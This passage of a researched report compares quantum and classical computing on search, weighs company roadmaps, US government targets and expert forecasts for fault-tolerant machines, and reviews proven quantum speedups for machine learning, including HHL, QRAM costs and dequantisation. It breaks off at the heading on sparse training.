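Suppose someone is searching N settings for the one that meets a condition, and checking each setting takes 1,000 basic operations on either a quantum or a classical computer. A quantum computer that performs one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, the rate at which Gidney's design supplies magic states, can check 40 settings per second. A classical core that performs three billion simple operations per second can check three million settings per second.

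The core does each check 75,000 times faster than the quantum computer. To search a list of N items, the quantum computer needs about √N checks and the core about N, so they both take 31 minutes when √N is 75,000 and N is 5.6 billion. The quantum computer is faster on longer lists.

Classical search is easy to split among cores, since each can check its own part of the list. A thousand cores make three billion checks per second, so √N has to be a thousand times larger than with one core before the quantum computer catches up. N is then a million times larger, and the quantum computer takes a thousand times longer to search the list.

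| Classical hardware | Checks per second | List size at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 3 million | 5.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 31 minutes |
| 1,000 cores | 3 billion | 5.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 22 days |
| 1 million cores | 3 trillion | 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 59 years |
| 1 A100 chip | 5 trillion | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 99 years |

The last row uses the A100's peak rate for operations on single bits, about 5,000 trillion per second, so a real search on the chip would be slower. But the example also favours the quantum computer, because it ignores the time needed to undo intermediate results and because one classical operation can often do the work of many Toffoli gates.

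Dividing the list among quantum computers helps less than dividing it among classical cores. A hundred quantum computers, each searching a hundredth of the list, finish only ten times sooner than one, because the search time grows with the square root of the list's length. A thousand quantum computers could bring the break-even time against a thousand cores back to 31 minutes, but each would need close to a million physical qubits, and a thousand cores make up only a modest computing cluster.

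With a quartic speedup, the quantum computer would break even with the million cores in under two minutes instead of 59 years.

### Whether better codes and faster gates have changed the conclusion

Faster production of magic states has shortened the break-even time. Going from 170 to 25 microseconds per Toffoli gate divides it by the square of 6.8, or about 46. Against classical hardware a thousand times faster than one core, the break-even time for Babbush and colleagues' simplest example falls from 100 days to about two days. For their annealing example it falls from 880 years to 19, which is still too long to be useful.

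Babbush and colleagues also calculated that the annealing example would break even after 32 days if Toffoli gates took 1.7 microseconds, and after less than eight hours if they took 0.17 microseconds. They thought that using many more qubits to make magic states in parallel could speed up the gates by ten to a hundred times, but that a thousandfold speedup would probably require a breakthrough. Classical chips have also become faster since then.

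The error-correcting codes that save the most qubits can make break-even times much longer. The 13,255-qubit design by Cain and colleagues averages 0.13 seconds per Toffoli gate. At that speed, the example that originally broke even with a single core in 2.4 hours would take about 170 years to do so. A machine this slow could still be useful for problems with an exponential speedup.

The best evidence for a practical gain in optimisation involves a speedup well above quadratic. In *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, Omanakuttan, He and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2025) studied random 8-SAT, in which a solver must set each variable to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving eight variables. They estimated that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would break even with classical computing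 at 179 variables, after 15 hours. By their formulas, the classical time grows roughly as the fourth power of the quantum time.

The classical computer in this comparison had only 46 cores, because the team limited its energy use to what the quantum computer would need for decoding errors. At 233 variables, the quantum computer would be 100 times faster but would still take 82 hours, and several thousand classical cores could roughly match it. With better error correction and hardware, the team projects a break-even time of about three hours for nine million qubits against a supercomputer with 725,760 cores. These results are for random 8-SAT, a standard test problem, and depend on a fitted formula for how the quantum algorithm improves as its circuit gets longer. They support the view that large speedups can make quantum computers useful for optimisation, but not that quadratic speedups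 can.

*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch of Google, 2026) reports that the advantages of quantum search and quantum linear algebra often shrink once you count all the computing resources a real problem requires. The exceptions it lists include code-breaking, the simulation of quantum systems and one specialised optimisation problem, but not training AI on ordinary data. A quantum algorithm for such training would need a speedup well beyond quadratic and a way to avoid reading the whole data set through a connection thousands of times slower than a graphics chip's.

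## Company roadmaps, government targets and expert forecasts

Several companies plan to deliver fault-tolerant quantum computers with at least 100 logical qubits in 2028 or 2029, and the US government is offering prizes for one that works in 2028. The planned machines could simulate simple models of materials, but most would be too small for the standard chemistry benchmark or for breaking RSA-2048. Companies have been fairly good at delivering their next planned machine but worse at delivering error-corrected qubits. Most industry insiders in one poll expected fault tolerance by 2030, though they disagreed about what the term means.

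### What the companies plan

Makers describe their plans in different units. Some give a logical error rate, while others give a number of operations or a circuit depth, the number of layers of gates that run one after another. Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues at NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, wanted to know what quantum computers could do for the centre's users. Their 2025 paper, *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing*, converts the public roadmaps of ten companies into common units. Its main rule of thumb is that a machine with a logical error rate of one in a million can run about a million operations. A program of that length would fail more often than not, so users would have to repeat it.

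The table's figures for IBM and QuEra (2026) come from the companies themselves, and Camps and colleagues collected the rest. Where a company gives only an error rate or a circuit depth, the table uses Camps and colleagues' rules to convert it into a number of operations.

| Machine | Due | Logical qubits | Logical error rate | Reliable operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra, Libra | 2028 | not stated | not stated | about 1 million |
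| Oxford Quantum Circuits, Titan | 2028 | 200 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million |
| IonQ | 2028 | 1,600 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10 million |
| Infleqtion | 2028 | 100 | not stated | 50 million |
| QuEra, next system | 2028 to 2029 | over 1,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | about 1 billion |
| IBM, Starling | 2029 | 200 | not stated | 100 million |
| Quantinuum, Apollo | 2029 | hundreds | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10 billion |
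| IonQ | 2029 | 8,000 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 trillion |
| Alice & Bob, Graphene | 2030 | 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million |
| IonQ | 2030 | 80,000 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 trillion |
| IBM, Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 | not stated | 1 billion |
| Oxford Quantum Circuits, Atlas | 2034 | 50,000 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 trillion |

Google has published six milestones but no dates for the later ones. It reached the first in 2019 and the second in 2023. Camps and colleagues assumed that each of the rest would take three years. Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which is developing a photonic machine, had not published roadmaps with usable figures by September 2025.

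The entry for Apollo may be too generous. Buhrman and Langer (2024) promised "millions of operations on hundreds of logical qubits" by the end of the decade when they announced Quantinuum's plan in *Technical perspective*. An error rate of 10<sup>−10</sup> would allow about ten billion operations. Quantinuum has since added a larger machine, Lumos, to its plans for the 2030s (Quantinuum, 2025).

IonQ plans by far the steepest increase in qubits. Its roadmap targets 256 physical qubits in 2026, 10,000 on one chip in 2027 and two million in 2030, about 7,800 times the 2026 target. IonQ would reach two million by linking many chips with light. In October 2026, the company named Superion 256 as its current computer.

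QuEra's plan relies more on better error-correcting codes. Its next system would have just over 20,000 physical qubits, or about 20 for each logical qubit. QuEra says it still has to speed up logical operations and decoding.

IBM needs to connect many chips. In August, IBM (2026) reported joining and cooling two refrigeration modules, each of which should hold thousands of qubits by the time Starling is ready. In November, IBM (2026) announced that the links between its chips transfer a quantum state with 99.3% fidelity. The target is 99.9%, which requires reducing the transfer error by a factor of seven.

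### What each machine could run

Camps and colleagues also collected more than 140 published estimates of the quantum computing resources that scientific calculations would need. The smallest calculations that look out of reach for classical computers take about 50 to 100 logical qubits and a million gates. Models from condensed-matter physics, such as grids of interacting spins, need the fewest resources because each spin can correspond to one qubit. Chemistry needs more gates, and high-energy physics needs the most.

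They chose several typical jobs from the cheaper end of each field:

- A condensed-matter model takes 200 logical qubits and a million gates.
- A molecule takes 1,000 logical qubits and a billion gates.
- A larger molecule takes 2,000 logical qubits and 100 billion gates.
- A problem in high-energy physics takes 250 logical qubits and a trillion gates.

The next table compares some of the planned machines with the condensed-matter model and the two benchmarks with detailed estimates. Simulating FeMoco, the metal cluster in a nitrogen-fixing enzyme, would take 1,137 logical qubits and 340 million Toffoli gates. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take about 1,400 logical qubits and roughly 700 million Toffoli gates in each of nine or so runs.

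| Machine | Condensed-matter model | FeMoco | RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra, Libra | only if it has 200 logical qubits | no | no |
| IonQ, 2028 | yes | too few operations | too few operations |
| IBM, Starling | yes | too few logical qubits | too few logical qubits |
| Quantinuum, Apollo | yes | probably too few logical qubits | too few logical qubits |
| QuEra, next system | yes | borderline | borderline |
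| IBM, Blue Jay | yes | yes | borderline |
| IonQ, 2029 | yes | yes | yes |

This comparison overstates what the machines can do because it counts only gates, and logical qubits also suffer errors while idle. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 has about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> opportunities for an error in each run, or around 100,000 for every Toffoli gate. If IonQ's error rate of 10<sup>−12</sup> applied to each logical qubit in every error-correction cycle, a run would have about 70 errors. A faster design or a better code could reduce that number, but a machine capable of "a trillion reliable operations" can't necessarily break RSA.

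Running time also rules out some jobs. Only two of the ten companies, Oxford Quantum Circuits and the neutral-atom company Pasqal, state how many logical operations their future machines will perform per second. For the others, Camps and colleagues used ranges from the literature. Their cheaper chemistry problem needs about ten runs of a billion gates each, or ten billion gates in all. That gives the following times:

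| Type of machine | Logical operations per second | Time for ten billion gates |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 100,000 to 10 million | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Trapped ions | 1,000 to 1 million | 2.8 hours to 116 days |
| Neutral atoms | 10 to 100,000 | 28 hours to 32 years |

Camps and colleagues regard a week as the practical time limit at NERSC. A neutral-atom machine could therefore have enough logical qubits for chemistry and still be too slow to use. Even the fastest superconducting machine in the table would need 116 days to simulate a molecule's motion, because the simulation takes around 100,000 repetitions.

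### The US government's targets

The US Department of Energy wants a useful fault-tolerant machine in 2028, a year before IBM expects to deliver Starling. In April, Gil (2026), the department's under secretary for science, asked an advisory committee for a roadmap to an error-corrected computer large enough for "revolutionary scientific advances". The department's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) set a goal of logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds", for use in chemistry, materials, and plasma and high-energy physics.

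According to Camps and colleagues, the department proposed a roadmap with later dates in 2024, with small error-corrected computers in five to ten years (2029 to 2034) and large ones in 10 to 20 years. Laboratory results improved quickly after that, but the new date also reflects a presidential order and a wish for the country to have such a machine first.

The criteria have changed too. In June, Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, described a competition for machines with 150 to 250 logical qubits and an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, able to run 100,000 "hard" operations. These are presumably gates such as T and Toffoli, and if so, a FeMoco calculation would need 3,400 times as many. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* reports that when the department launched the competition in September, the minimum was down to 100 logical qubits, but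 machines had to run hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations. Teams that reach the minimum share up to $100 million. Two more pools of up to $50 million each are for machines with 150 and 200 logical qubits.

On the published schedules, only QuEra's next system could meet these criteria in 2028, and only if it arrives at the early end of its range. Titan and the machines IonQ and Infleqtion plan for that year would run too few operations. Companies may have faster, unpublished plans. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Launches $215M Quantum Genesis Q Competition* reports that only $2.5 million of the $215 million in prize money comes from the 2026 budget and that Congress has yet to provide the rest.

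The advisory committee's quantum group was positive about the coming decade but more careful about dates. The people it interviewed, many of them from hardware companies, disagreed about timelines (Grassellino, 2026, *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report*). The group recommended that, when deciding whether to build a national quantum facility, the department consider whether the machines run reliably and whether scientists have good uses for them, as well as the number of logical qubits.

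The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, has a later date and a harder test. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative asks whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA assesses companies in three stages:

1. In Stage A, a company describes a machine that it could plausibly build in the near term, for up to $1 million.
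2. In Stage B, it produces a research plan that identifies the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them, for up to $15 million.
3. In Stage C, government experts test whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it would work as intended, for up to $300 million.

By 8 October 2026, six companies were in Stage C of DARPA's quantum benchmarking programme: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Quantinuum, QuEra and five others were in Stage B, while Google and the French company Quandela were in Stage A. The stages are a poor guide to which company is ahead, since Google and Quantinuum have some of the best published error-correction results. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C through an earlier DARPA programme, as The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* explains. A place in Stage C means DARPA found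 a company's plan credible enough to test. IonQ's tests run through 2029, so DARPA may not reach a conclusion about its hardware for years.

DARPA considers it more likely than not that at least one company will pass its test by 2033, reasoning that the companies face different obstacles, so one could fail without the others failing. If the six companies in Stage C each had an independent 11% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. But the companies share some obstacles. All of them need customers with problems valuable enough to justify the machine's cost, and if useful algorithms remain scarce, every company could fail the test even if its hardware works.

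DARPA's confidence has grown during the programme. Micah Stoutimore, its managing director, said in March that success by 2033 "now seems likely", though he couldn't tell which team would achieve it (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). His opinion deserves more weight than a manufacturer's forecast because he has seen confidential plans and prototype data from more than 20 companies, and DARPA doesn't sell quantum computers.

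### How earlier roadmaps turned out

Quantinuum largely kept its most recent major promise. In September 2024 it announced Helios for 2025, with roadmap targets of 96 physical qubits, 50 logical qubits and an error rate of one in 10,000. Helios went on sale in November 2025 with 98 physical qubits and 48 logical ones, according to QNI's *Quantinuum*, an anonymous dossier on the company. In a 2026 test, its logical two-qubit gates failed only 7 times in 100,000, which beats the target error rate, but the result is hard to compare with the target because the test used two logical qubits, not 50.

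Quantinuum has also made progress on what those tests lacked. In December 2026, it reported a complete set of fault-tolerant gates with live decoding, using a code that holds eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones.

Apollo is a much larger step. If each increase of two in code distance continued to cut errors by a factor of 12, as in Helios's storage tests, going from 7 gate errors in 100,000 to one in ten billion would require raising the distance from 5 to 17. A colour-code logical qubit at that distance takes 433 ions, including check qubits, so the 5,000 physical qubits that Camps and colleagues list for Apollo would provide only 11 logical qubits. To reach hundreds, Quantinuum would need much denser codes, which it has so far tested on a small scale.

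IBM has met one of its two main targets for 2026. Its roadmap called for circuits of 7,500 gates on its Nighthawk chip, and in September it introduced a version that runs more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits. For 2027, it plans to link two larger chips into a 1,040-qubit system that can run 10,000 operations. These machines don't use full error correction, so they provide little evidence about whether Starling will be on time.

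Kookaburra is a more important target for Starling. This module combines a quantum memory with a unit for logical operations, and IBM planned to demonstrate it in 2026. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* said IBM would very probably present it at its conference in mid-November, but IBM's announcement on the opening day covers Nighthawk and doesn't mention Kookaburra. IBM's 2022 roadmap used the same name for a system of more than 4,000 qubits due in 2025. That roadmap was a poor guide to the current design, though IBM had a good technical reason for the change. The new version is far smaller but more useful as a step towards fault tolerance.

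QuEra hasn't kept to its older roadmap. The company promised 10 logical qubits in 2024, 30 in 2025 on at least 3,000 physical qubits, and 100 in 2026 on at least 10,000. When it presented its new plan in June 2026, it described two existing machines, the 256-qubit analog computer Aquila and Gemini, a system with "logical-qubit capabilities", and said that Libra would be its first fault-tolerant computer. The new plan doesn't include the 10,000-qubit machine. Researchers have demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits on neutral atoms, close to the promised 100, but with far fewer atoms and weaker error protection than the roadmap implied.

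Infleqtion's target for 2026 was ten logical qubits, built from 8,000 physical qubits and running circuits a thousand layers deep. It ran 30 logical qubits in September, but their code can only detect errors, not correct them, so most runs of a thousand layers would have to be discarded.

These four companies are a small sample. They mostly kept their promises to deliver a better version of an existing machine within a year or two, at least in the number of physical qubits. Plans for logical qubits slipped, or the companies met them with qubits of lower quality than readers would have expected. Makers also revise their roadmaps often. IBM (2026) says its work has "remained on course" since last year, but it measures this against a plan published in 2025. The 2029 dates are three years away and depend on a kind of machine that nobody has yet built, so past deliveries of physical qubits are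 weak evidence that the companies will meet them.

### What experts and analysts expect

McKinsey's *Enabling the next frontier of quantum computing* reports that more than 65% of participants at one of its roundtables expected fault-tolerant quantum computing by 2030. About 30 industry leaders and academics took part, so the figure represents roughly 20 people, many of whom work for companies that need investors to believe in an early date. Participants also disagreed about what counted as fault-tolerant. Some required large-scale error correction, while others thought limited correction could already support useful applications.

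Another answer from the same discussion suggests that participants used such terms loosely. About 55% said they had a quantum application "in production", up from 33% a year earlier. They agreed that "in production" meant the application had an advantage over classical methods, but it didn't have to be fully developed or commercially viable. The share would surely have been much lower under a stricter definition.

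Each year the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asks experts how likely it is that, by a given date, a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In 2024, 32 experts answered by choosing ranges of probability. For the next ten years, the low ends of their ranges averaged 19% and the high ends 34%. Most of them could therefore have expected fault tolerance by 2030 without expecting a code-breaking machine by 2034. They answered before Gidney published his lower estimate in 2025, so they might well give higher figures now.

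The research firm Forrester is much more optimistic. In 2026 it brought its forecast for practical business uses forward to 2030, "much earlier" than it had expected in 2024, and it now also expects quantum computers to break RSA-2048 by 2030. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* cites better logical qubits, IBM's plan for 10,000 physical qubits by 2029 and an estimate that 1,399 logical qubits could break RSA in under a week. The post calls this estimate a "demonstration", but it is a calculation about a machine that doesn't exist. The post also variously describes practical use by 2030 as "likely", "plausible" and "feasible", and gives no probability.

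The makers' own plans provide little support for Forrester's code-breaking date. IBM's planned 2029 machine would have a seventh of the logical qubits needed. Alice & Bob plans 2,000 physical qubits for 2030, less than a tenth of the 22,593 its own researchers helped estimate. Among the machines in the table, only IonQ's comfortably exceed the required numbers of logical qubits and gates by 2030, and building the largest would require IonQ to increase its physical qubits several thousandfold. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, recommends replacing vulnerable encryption immediately. That is sensible even if the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2030 is small, because replacement takes years and attackers can store encrypted data now to read later.

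### A statistical forecast from 2020

In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and the physicist Jess Riedel tried to forecast progress from data instead of opinion. They collected the physical qubit counts and gate error rates of existing machines and combined them into one measure, the "generalised logical qubit". It divides a machine's number of physical qubits by the number that error correction would need for each logical qubit at that machine's error rate. They assumed that both qubit counts and error rates would continue to improve exponentially. They thought this was optimistic, so they treated the resulting dates as early ones.

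"Forecasting timelines of quantum computing" (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that any quantum computer could break RSA-2048 before 2039.

The first forecast has held up well. By the end of 2025, superconducting machines had stored logical qubits but had not run a useful error-corrected calculation, and their logical gates were still unreliable in 2026. Trapped-ion machines have progressed faster, but the forecast didn't cover them.

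The second forecast now looks too confident. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress, but the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has since fallen at least 200-fold. If the largest machines doubled their physical qubit count every two years, that reduction would bring the date forward by about 15 years. The designs that need fewer qubits are harder to build or slower to run, so the real change is probably smaller, but it is still large enough that 2039 no longer works as a lower limit.

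### Fault tolerance without many useful machines

A quantum computer of any size is fault-tolerant if it corrects errors while it calculates. Helios's eight logical qubits with live decoding may already qualify under a loose definition, but an ordinary laptop can simulate eight perfect qubits. The forecast of "fault tolerance by 2030" could therefore come true with a machine that has no practical use.

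The next level is a machine that scientists would want to use, which needs 50 to 100 logical qubits and at least a million reliable operations. QuEra's Libra and IBM's Starling should pass this level if the companies keep to their plans, and both companies intend to offer access through the cloud or their own data centres. Two or three such machines would be enough to make the forecast right in a stronger sense, even if the thousands of other quantum computers in some forecasts for 2030 corrected no errors.

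Commercial usefulness is harder still to achieve, because the answers have to be worth more than the machine costs. Camps and colleagues suggest that if a machine lasts three years, a calculation that occupies it for a month should be worth at least a thirty-sixth of the total cost of buying and running the machine. At 1,000 logical operations per second, their less demanding chemistry problem would take 116 days. The machine could finish about three such problems a year, so each answer would have to be worth about a tenth of that total cost.

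## What has been proved about quantum speedups for training AI

Quantum computers could solve some mathematical problems in machine learning in exponentially fewer steps than known classical methods. Most proofs of these speedups assume that the data is already in a quantum memory or that the user needs only a small part of the answer, and none covers the way developers train today's language models. For several tasks, researchers have since found classical algorithms that are nearly as good.

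### The linear-equations algorithm

Many proposals for faster machine learning build on HHL, a method named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who introduced it in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008). It deals with systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is an N × N table of known coefficients, b is a list of N known numbers and x is the list of N unknowns. Fitting a simple statistical model to data often means solving such a system.

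The algorithm has four steps:

1. The computer encodes b in the amplitudes of log<sub>2</sub> N qubits. Forty qubits are enough for a trillion numbers.
2. It lets the state evolve under a rule based on A. This separates b into components that A only stretches or shrinks, and records the factor (the eigenvalue) for each.
3. It divides each component by its factor. If A doubles one component of x and triples another, dividing by 2 and 3 recovers x. This step succeeds only some of the time, so the computer has to repeat it.
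4. The amplitudes now hold x, and the user measures some overall property of it.

The running time grows as log(N) × s²κ²/ε, where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, κ is the condition number (the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest), and ε is the error the user accepts. Later versions reduce this to roughly log(N) × sκ/ε. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) also improved the dependence on precision. As ε shrinks, the time its method takes to prepare the output state grows only as log(1/ε). A leading classical method takes about N × s√κ × log(1/ε) steps.

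For a system of a trillion equations with ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 10 and an error of 1%, the quantum formula, log(N) × sκ/ε, gives about 400,000 steps, and the classical formula gives about 150 trillion. Both figures ignore constant factors.

There is good evidence that no classical algorithm can match this speed in general. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed how to rewrite any quantum calculation, including Shor's factoring algorithm, as a system of linear equations. A classical method as fast as theirs could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which few researchers think possible. But the equations this produces are very artificial, and the proof doesn't show that the equations in machine learning are equally hard for classical computers.

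### Aaronson's conditions

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published in 2015, lists four conditions for an exponential speedup:

1. The computer can load b quickly. Even with a quantum memory, this is easy only if b has no few entries that dwarf the rest, or if the memory also stores extra information about where they are.
2. It can quickly apply the rule based on A, for example because A is sparse (nearly all its entries are zero) and a quantum memory holds the positions of the others.
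3. A is well-conditioned, meaning that κ is small. If κ grows in proportion to N, so does the running time.
4. The user wants only a summary of x, such as its largest entries or its similarity to another list.

The trillion-equation example shows how much the first and last conditions matter. If the computer has to load the data one number at a time, loading takes 11 trillion steps, because the list b has a trillion entries and A has ten trillion nonzero entries. The advantage over the classical method then falls from a factor of about 360 million to about 13, which is far too small to make up for slow quantum gates. To read out all of x, the user needs at least a trillion runs of 400,000 steps each, because the measurement that ends each run reveals very little. That takes over 2,700 times as many steps as the classical method.

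An application can satisfy all four conditions and still have no exponential advantage, because the restrictions may also make the problem easier for a classical computer. Aaronson's example is a 2013 quantum algorithm that assigns a new item to one of two groups. Its running time grows as 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, and only logarithmically with the amount of data. It works with a straightforward quantum memory only if the data is fairly uniform, and in that case a classical computer can estimate the same answer from random samples in time that grows as 1/ε². At an error of 1%, the quantum algorithm takes about a hundredth as many steps as the classical one.

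Exponential speedups are more secure when random samples of the data reveal little. If one of two n-entry lists is available only as its Fourier transform, which mixes all the entries together, a classical computer needs at least about √n/log n steps to compare the lists. A quantum computer needs only about log n steps if it can prepare both lists quickly.

The most complete application that Aaronson knew of was a method for calculating how objects scatter radio waves. It avoids the loading problem because the computer can work out the entries of A and b from a description of the object. A language model's training data can't be computed this way, because no short formula generates the text of the internet. The method's designers also couldn't rule out an equally fast classical algorithm.

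### Quantum memory

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is the usual proposal for loading ordinary data. Given a superposition of addresses, it would return a superposition that pairs each address with the entry stored there. All N entries would still have to be written into it once, but each later lookup might take time proportional to log N.

The best-known QRAM design, the bucket brigade, sends the address through a branching tree of switches. For a trillion entries, the tree has only 40 levels, so a lookup is quick, but it needs about a trillion switches. According to *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021), the number of extra qubits QRAM needs is proportional to the number of entries. A lookup over a superposition of all addresses involves every switch in the tree, while a signal in classical memory can follow one path to one entry.

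In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) distinguish active from passive designs. In an active QRAM, outside equipment controls every switch, for instance with laser pulses or chips that correct errors. A trillion switches would therefore come with roughly a trillion small classical processors, which the owner could use to solve the problem directly.

Jaques and Rattew proved this objection for a broad class of matrix calculations. Where the quantum computer needs at least k memory lookups, the processors need about k multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers. The processors can share the work so that each multiplication takes about as long as one lookup, so the quantum computer has no advantage that grows with the size of the problem. The one exception they found involves sparse matrices at a scale where the length of wiring matters but the speed of light doesn't, and they consider this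 the least realistic of the cases they studied.

A passive QRAM would avoid the objection because the signal would travel through it without outside control, like light through a lens. But without that control, the device can't correct its errors while it runs. Jaques and Rattew conclude that each part of a QRAM with N entries might need an error rate of about 1/N, or one in a trillion for a trillion entries. Good two-qubit gates today fail several times in 10,000 uses. Other researchers have found that the bucket brigade tolerates noise better than critics first thought. Jaques and Rattew still think existing proposals are unlikely to lead to a large passive QRAM that takes few resources to run.

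By a rough calculation, an error-corrected bucket brigade for a trillion entries would need at least a trillion logical qubits. At QuEra's planned ratio of 20 physical qubits per logical qubit, that is at least 20 trillion physical qubits, or ten million times IonQ's target for 2030. A simple circuit that goes through the table one entry at a time needs far fewer qubits but about a trillion Toffoli gates. At one gate every 25 microseconds, a single lookup would take about 290 days. Designs in between use more qubits to shorten the lookup.

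Small quantum memories are much more practical. Algorithms for factoring and chemistry look up values in tables of roughly 30,000 to 30 million bits, and their designers already count all the resources each lookup uses. Papers on machine learning often leave these out. For example, *Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) follows what it calls "standard practice" in assuming that a lookup takes almost no time, whatever the size of the memory.

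### How classical algorithms caught up

Some exponential speedups have disappeared even under the assumption that QRAM adds no overhead. In 2016, two computer scientists published a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which suggest films or products to users. It was one of the most practical proposals in the field. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that does the same job almost as well. Researchers call this kind of result dequantisation.

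A recommendation system starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. Both algorithms assume the table has low rank, which means a small number of underlying tastes explain most of the preferences. The quantum algorithm loads the table, keeps the part that these tastes explain, and measures it to pick a product. Its running time depends on the logarithm of the number of users and products.

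In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang argues that the usual comparison between quantum and classical algorithms was unfair, because the quantum algorithm got its data in a form that let it prepare quantum states quickly, while the classical algorithm got a plain list. Tang's classical algorithm gets a similar advantage from a fairly simple data structure, which lets it quickly draw random entries from a list x, with probability proportional to the square of each entry. Measuring a quantum state that holds x would produce entries with the same probabilities.

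Such samples can be used to estimate the sum of the products of two lists' entries. If x is (3, 4) and y is (1, 2), that sum is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The squares of x's entries are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, so the algorithm picks the first position 36% of the time and the second 64% of the time. Each time, it divides y's entry at that position by x's and multiplies by 25, which gives 8.33 or 12.5. The average is 0.36 × 8.33 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 11. Even for lists with a trillion entries, the number of samples needed depends on the accuracy and not on the length.

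Tang's algorithm samples a modest number of rows and columns, finds the main tastes in this much smaller table and uses them to draw a recommendation. It removed the exponential quantum speedup and was exponentially faster than earlier classical algorithms. Similar methods soon removed the exponential quantum speedups for clustering, for low-rank linear equations and for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a data set. The speedup for principal component analysis no longer exists for ordinary data with a few dominant patterns, though Spiropulu and Neven still list it as exponential in their essay and name only data transfer as a drawback.

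Smaller speedups remain for the many matrix calculations that amount to applying a polynomial of degree k. A quantum computer needs about k memory lookups, while leading classical sampling methods take time that grows as k<sup>9</sup>, according to Jaques and Rattew. For k = 10, that is 10 versus 1 billion, before constant factors. The gap may narrow as classical methods improve, and it is useful only if QRAM requires few resources.

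Exponential speedups also survive for some problems whose data isn't dominated by a few patterns, including sparse, high-rank systems of linear equations. As a rule of thumb, Tang expects that low-dimensional problems will probably lose their exponential speedups. This is bad news for machine learning, because Tang thinks the quantum algorithms for low-dimensional data were the most practical ones.

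### An algorithm for very wide networks

Spiropulu and Neven estimate how much quantum hardware could speed up the training of neural networks. If a network has about as many weights as there are training examples, n, then t passes through the data take about t × n² steps on classical hardware. They estimate that quantum hardware would need n + t × log n steps, where the first term is the number of steps needed to load the QRAM. For a trillion examples and 100 passes, that is 10<sup>12</sup> steps instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, or a hundred trillion times fewer.

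The estimate rests on an algorithm from *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks* (Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd, 2021), which was designed for an idealised kind of network. When a network is extremely wide, training changes each weight so little that the result can be found by solving n linear equations, one for each training example. The coefficients of these equations form a table called the neural tangent kernel, where each entry measures how strongly training on one example affects the network's prediction for another.

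Making the network deeper shrinks the entries that link different examples. The table then comes close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its condition number approaches 1. The algorithm keeps only about log n entries in each row and solves the equations with a method derived from HHL. The design therefore meets Aaronson's conditions on A. In tests on images of handwritten digits, it also appeared able to meet his conditions on loading and reading out, given QRAM. These tests ran on classical computers and used few images, at most 512 in the main test.

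Each run outputs one yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an image shows an 8 or a 9, and never the weights of a trained network. Every further prediction takes another run with the whole data set in QRAM. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of words or word fragments each time it adds one to the text. The formula n + t × log n doesn't include the computation needed to use the model.

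The idealised network is also unlike a language model. Its theory describes networks whose internal features stay nearly fixed during training, whereas modern networks owe much of their success to learning useful features. The depth required for the guarantee also grows with the amount of training data. A trillion examples would require at least 220 layers, and more if some examples are very similar.

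A classical computer may be able to exploit the same simplifications. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the entries that link different training examples are zero. The prediction is then a vote in which each training example counts according to its similarity to the new one. If the vote is decisive, a quantum computer needs few measurements to find the winner. A classical computer can instead sample training examples at random, and the number it needs depends in the same way on how decisive the vote is. In the tests on fully connected networks, this version was as accurate as the exact calculation.

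Zlokapa and colleagues argue that Tang's results don't threaten the version with log n entries per row, because its matrix doesn't have low rank. But Jaques and Rattew report that researchers have since also dequantised calculations with a sparse matrix and a low-degree polynomial, and a low-degree polynomial is enough to invert a matrix that is almost the identity. The exponential advantage is therefore doubtful in the case where the theory of the algorithm is strongest.

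### Sparse training

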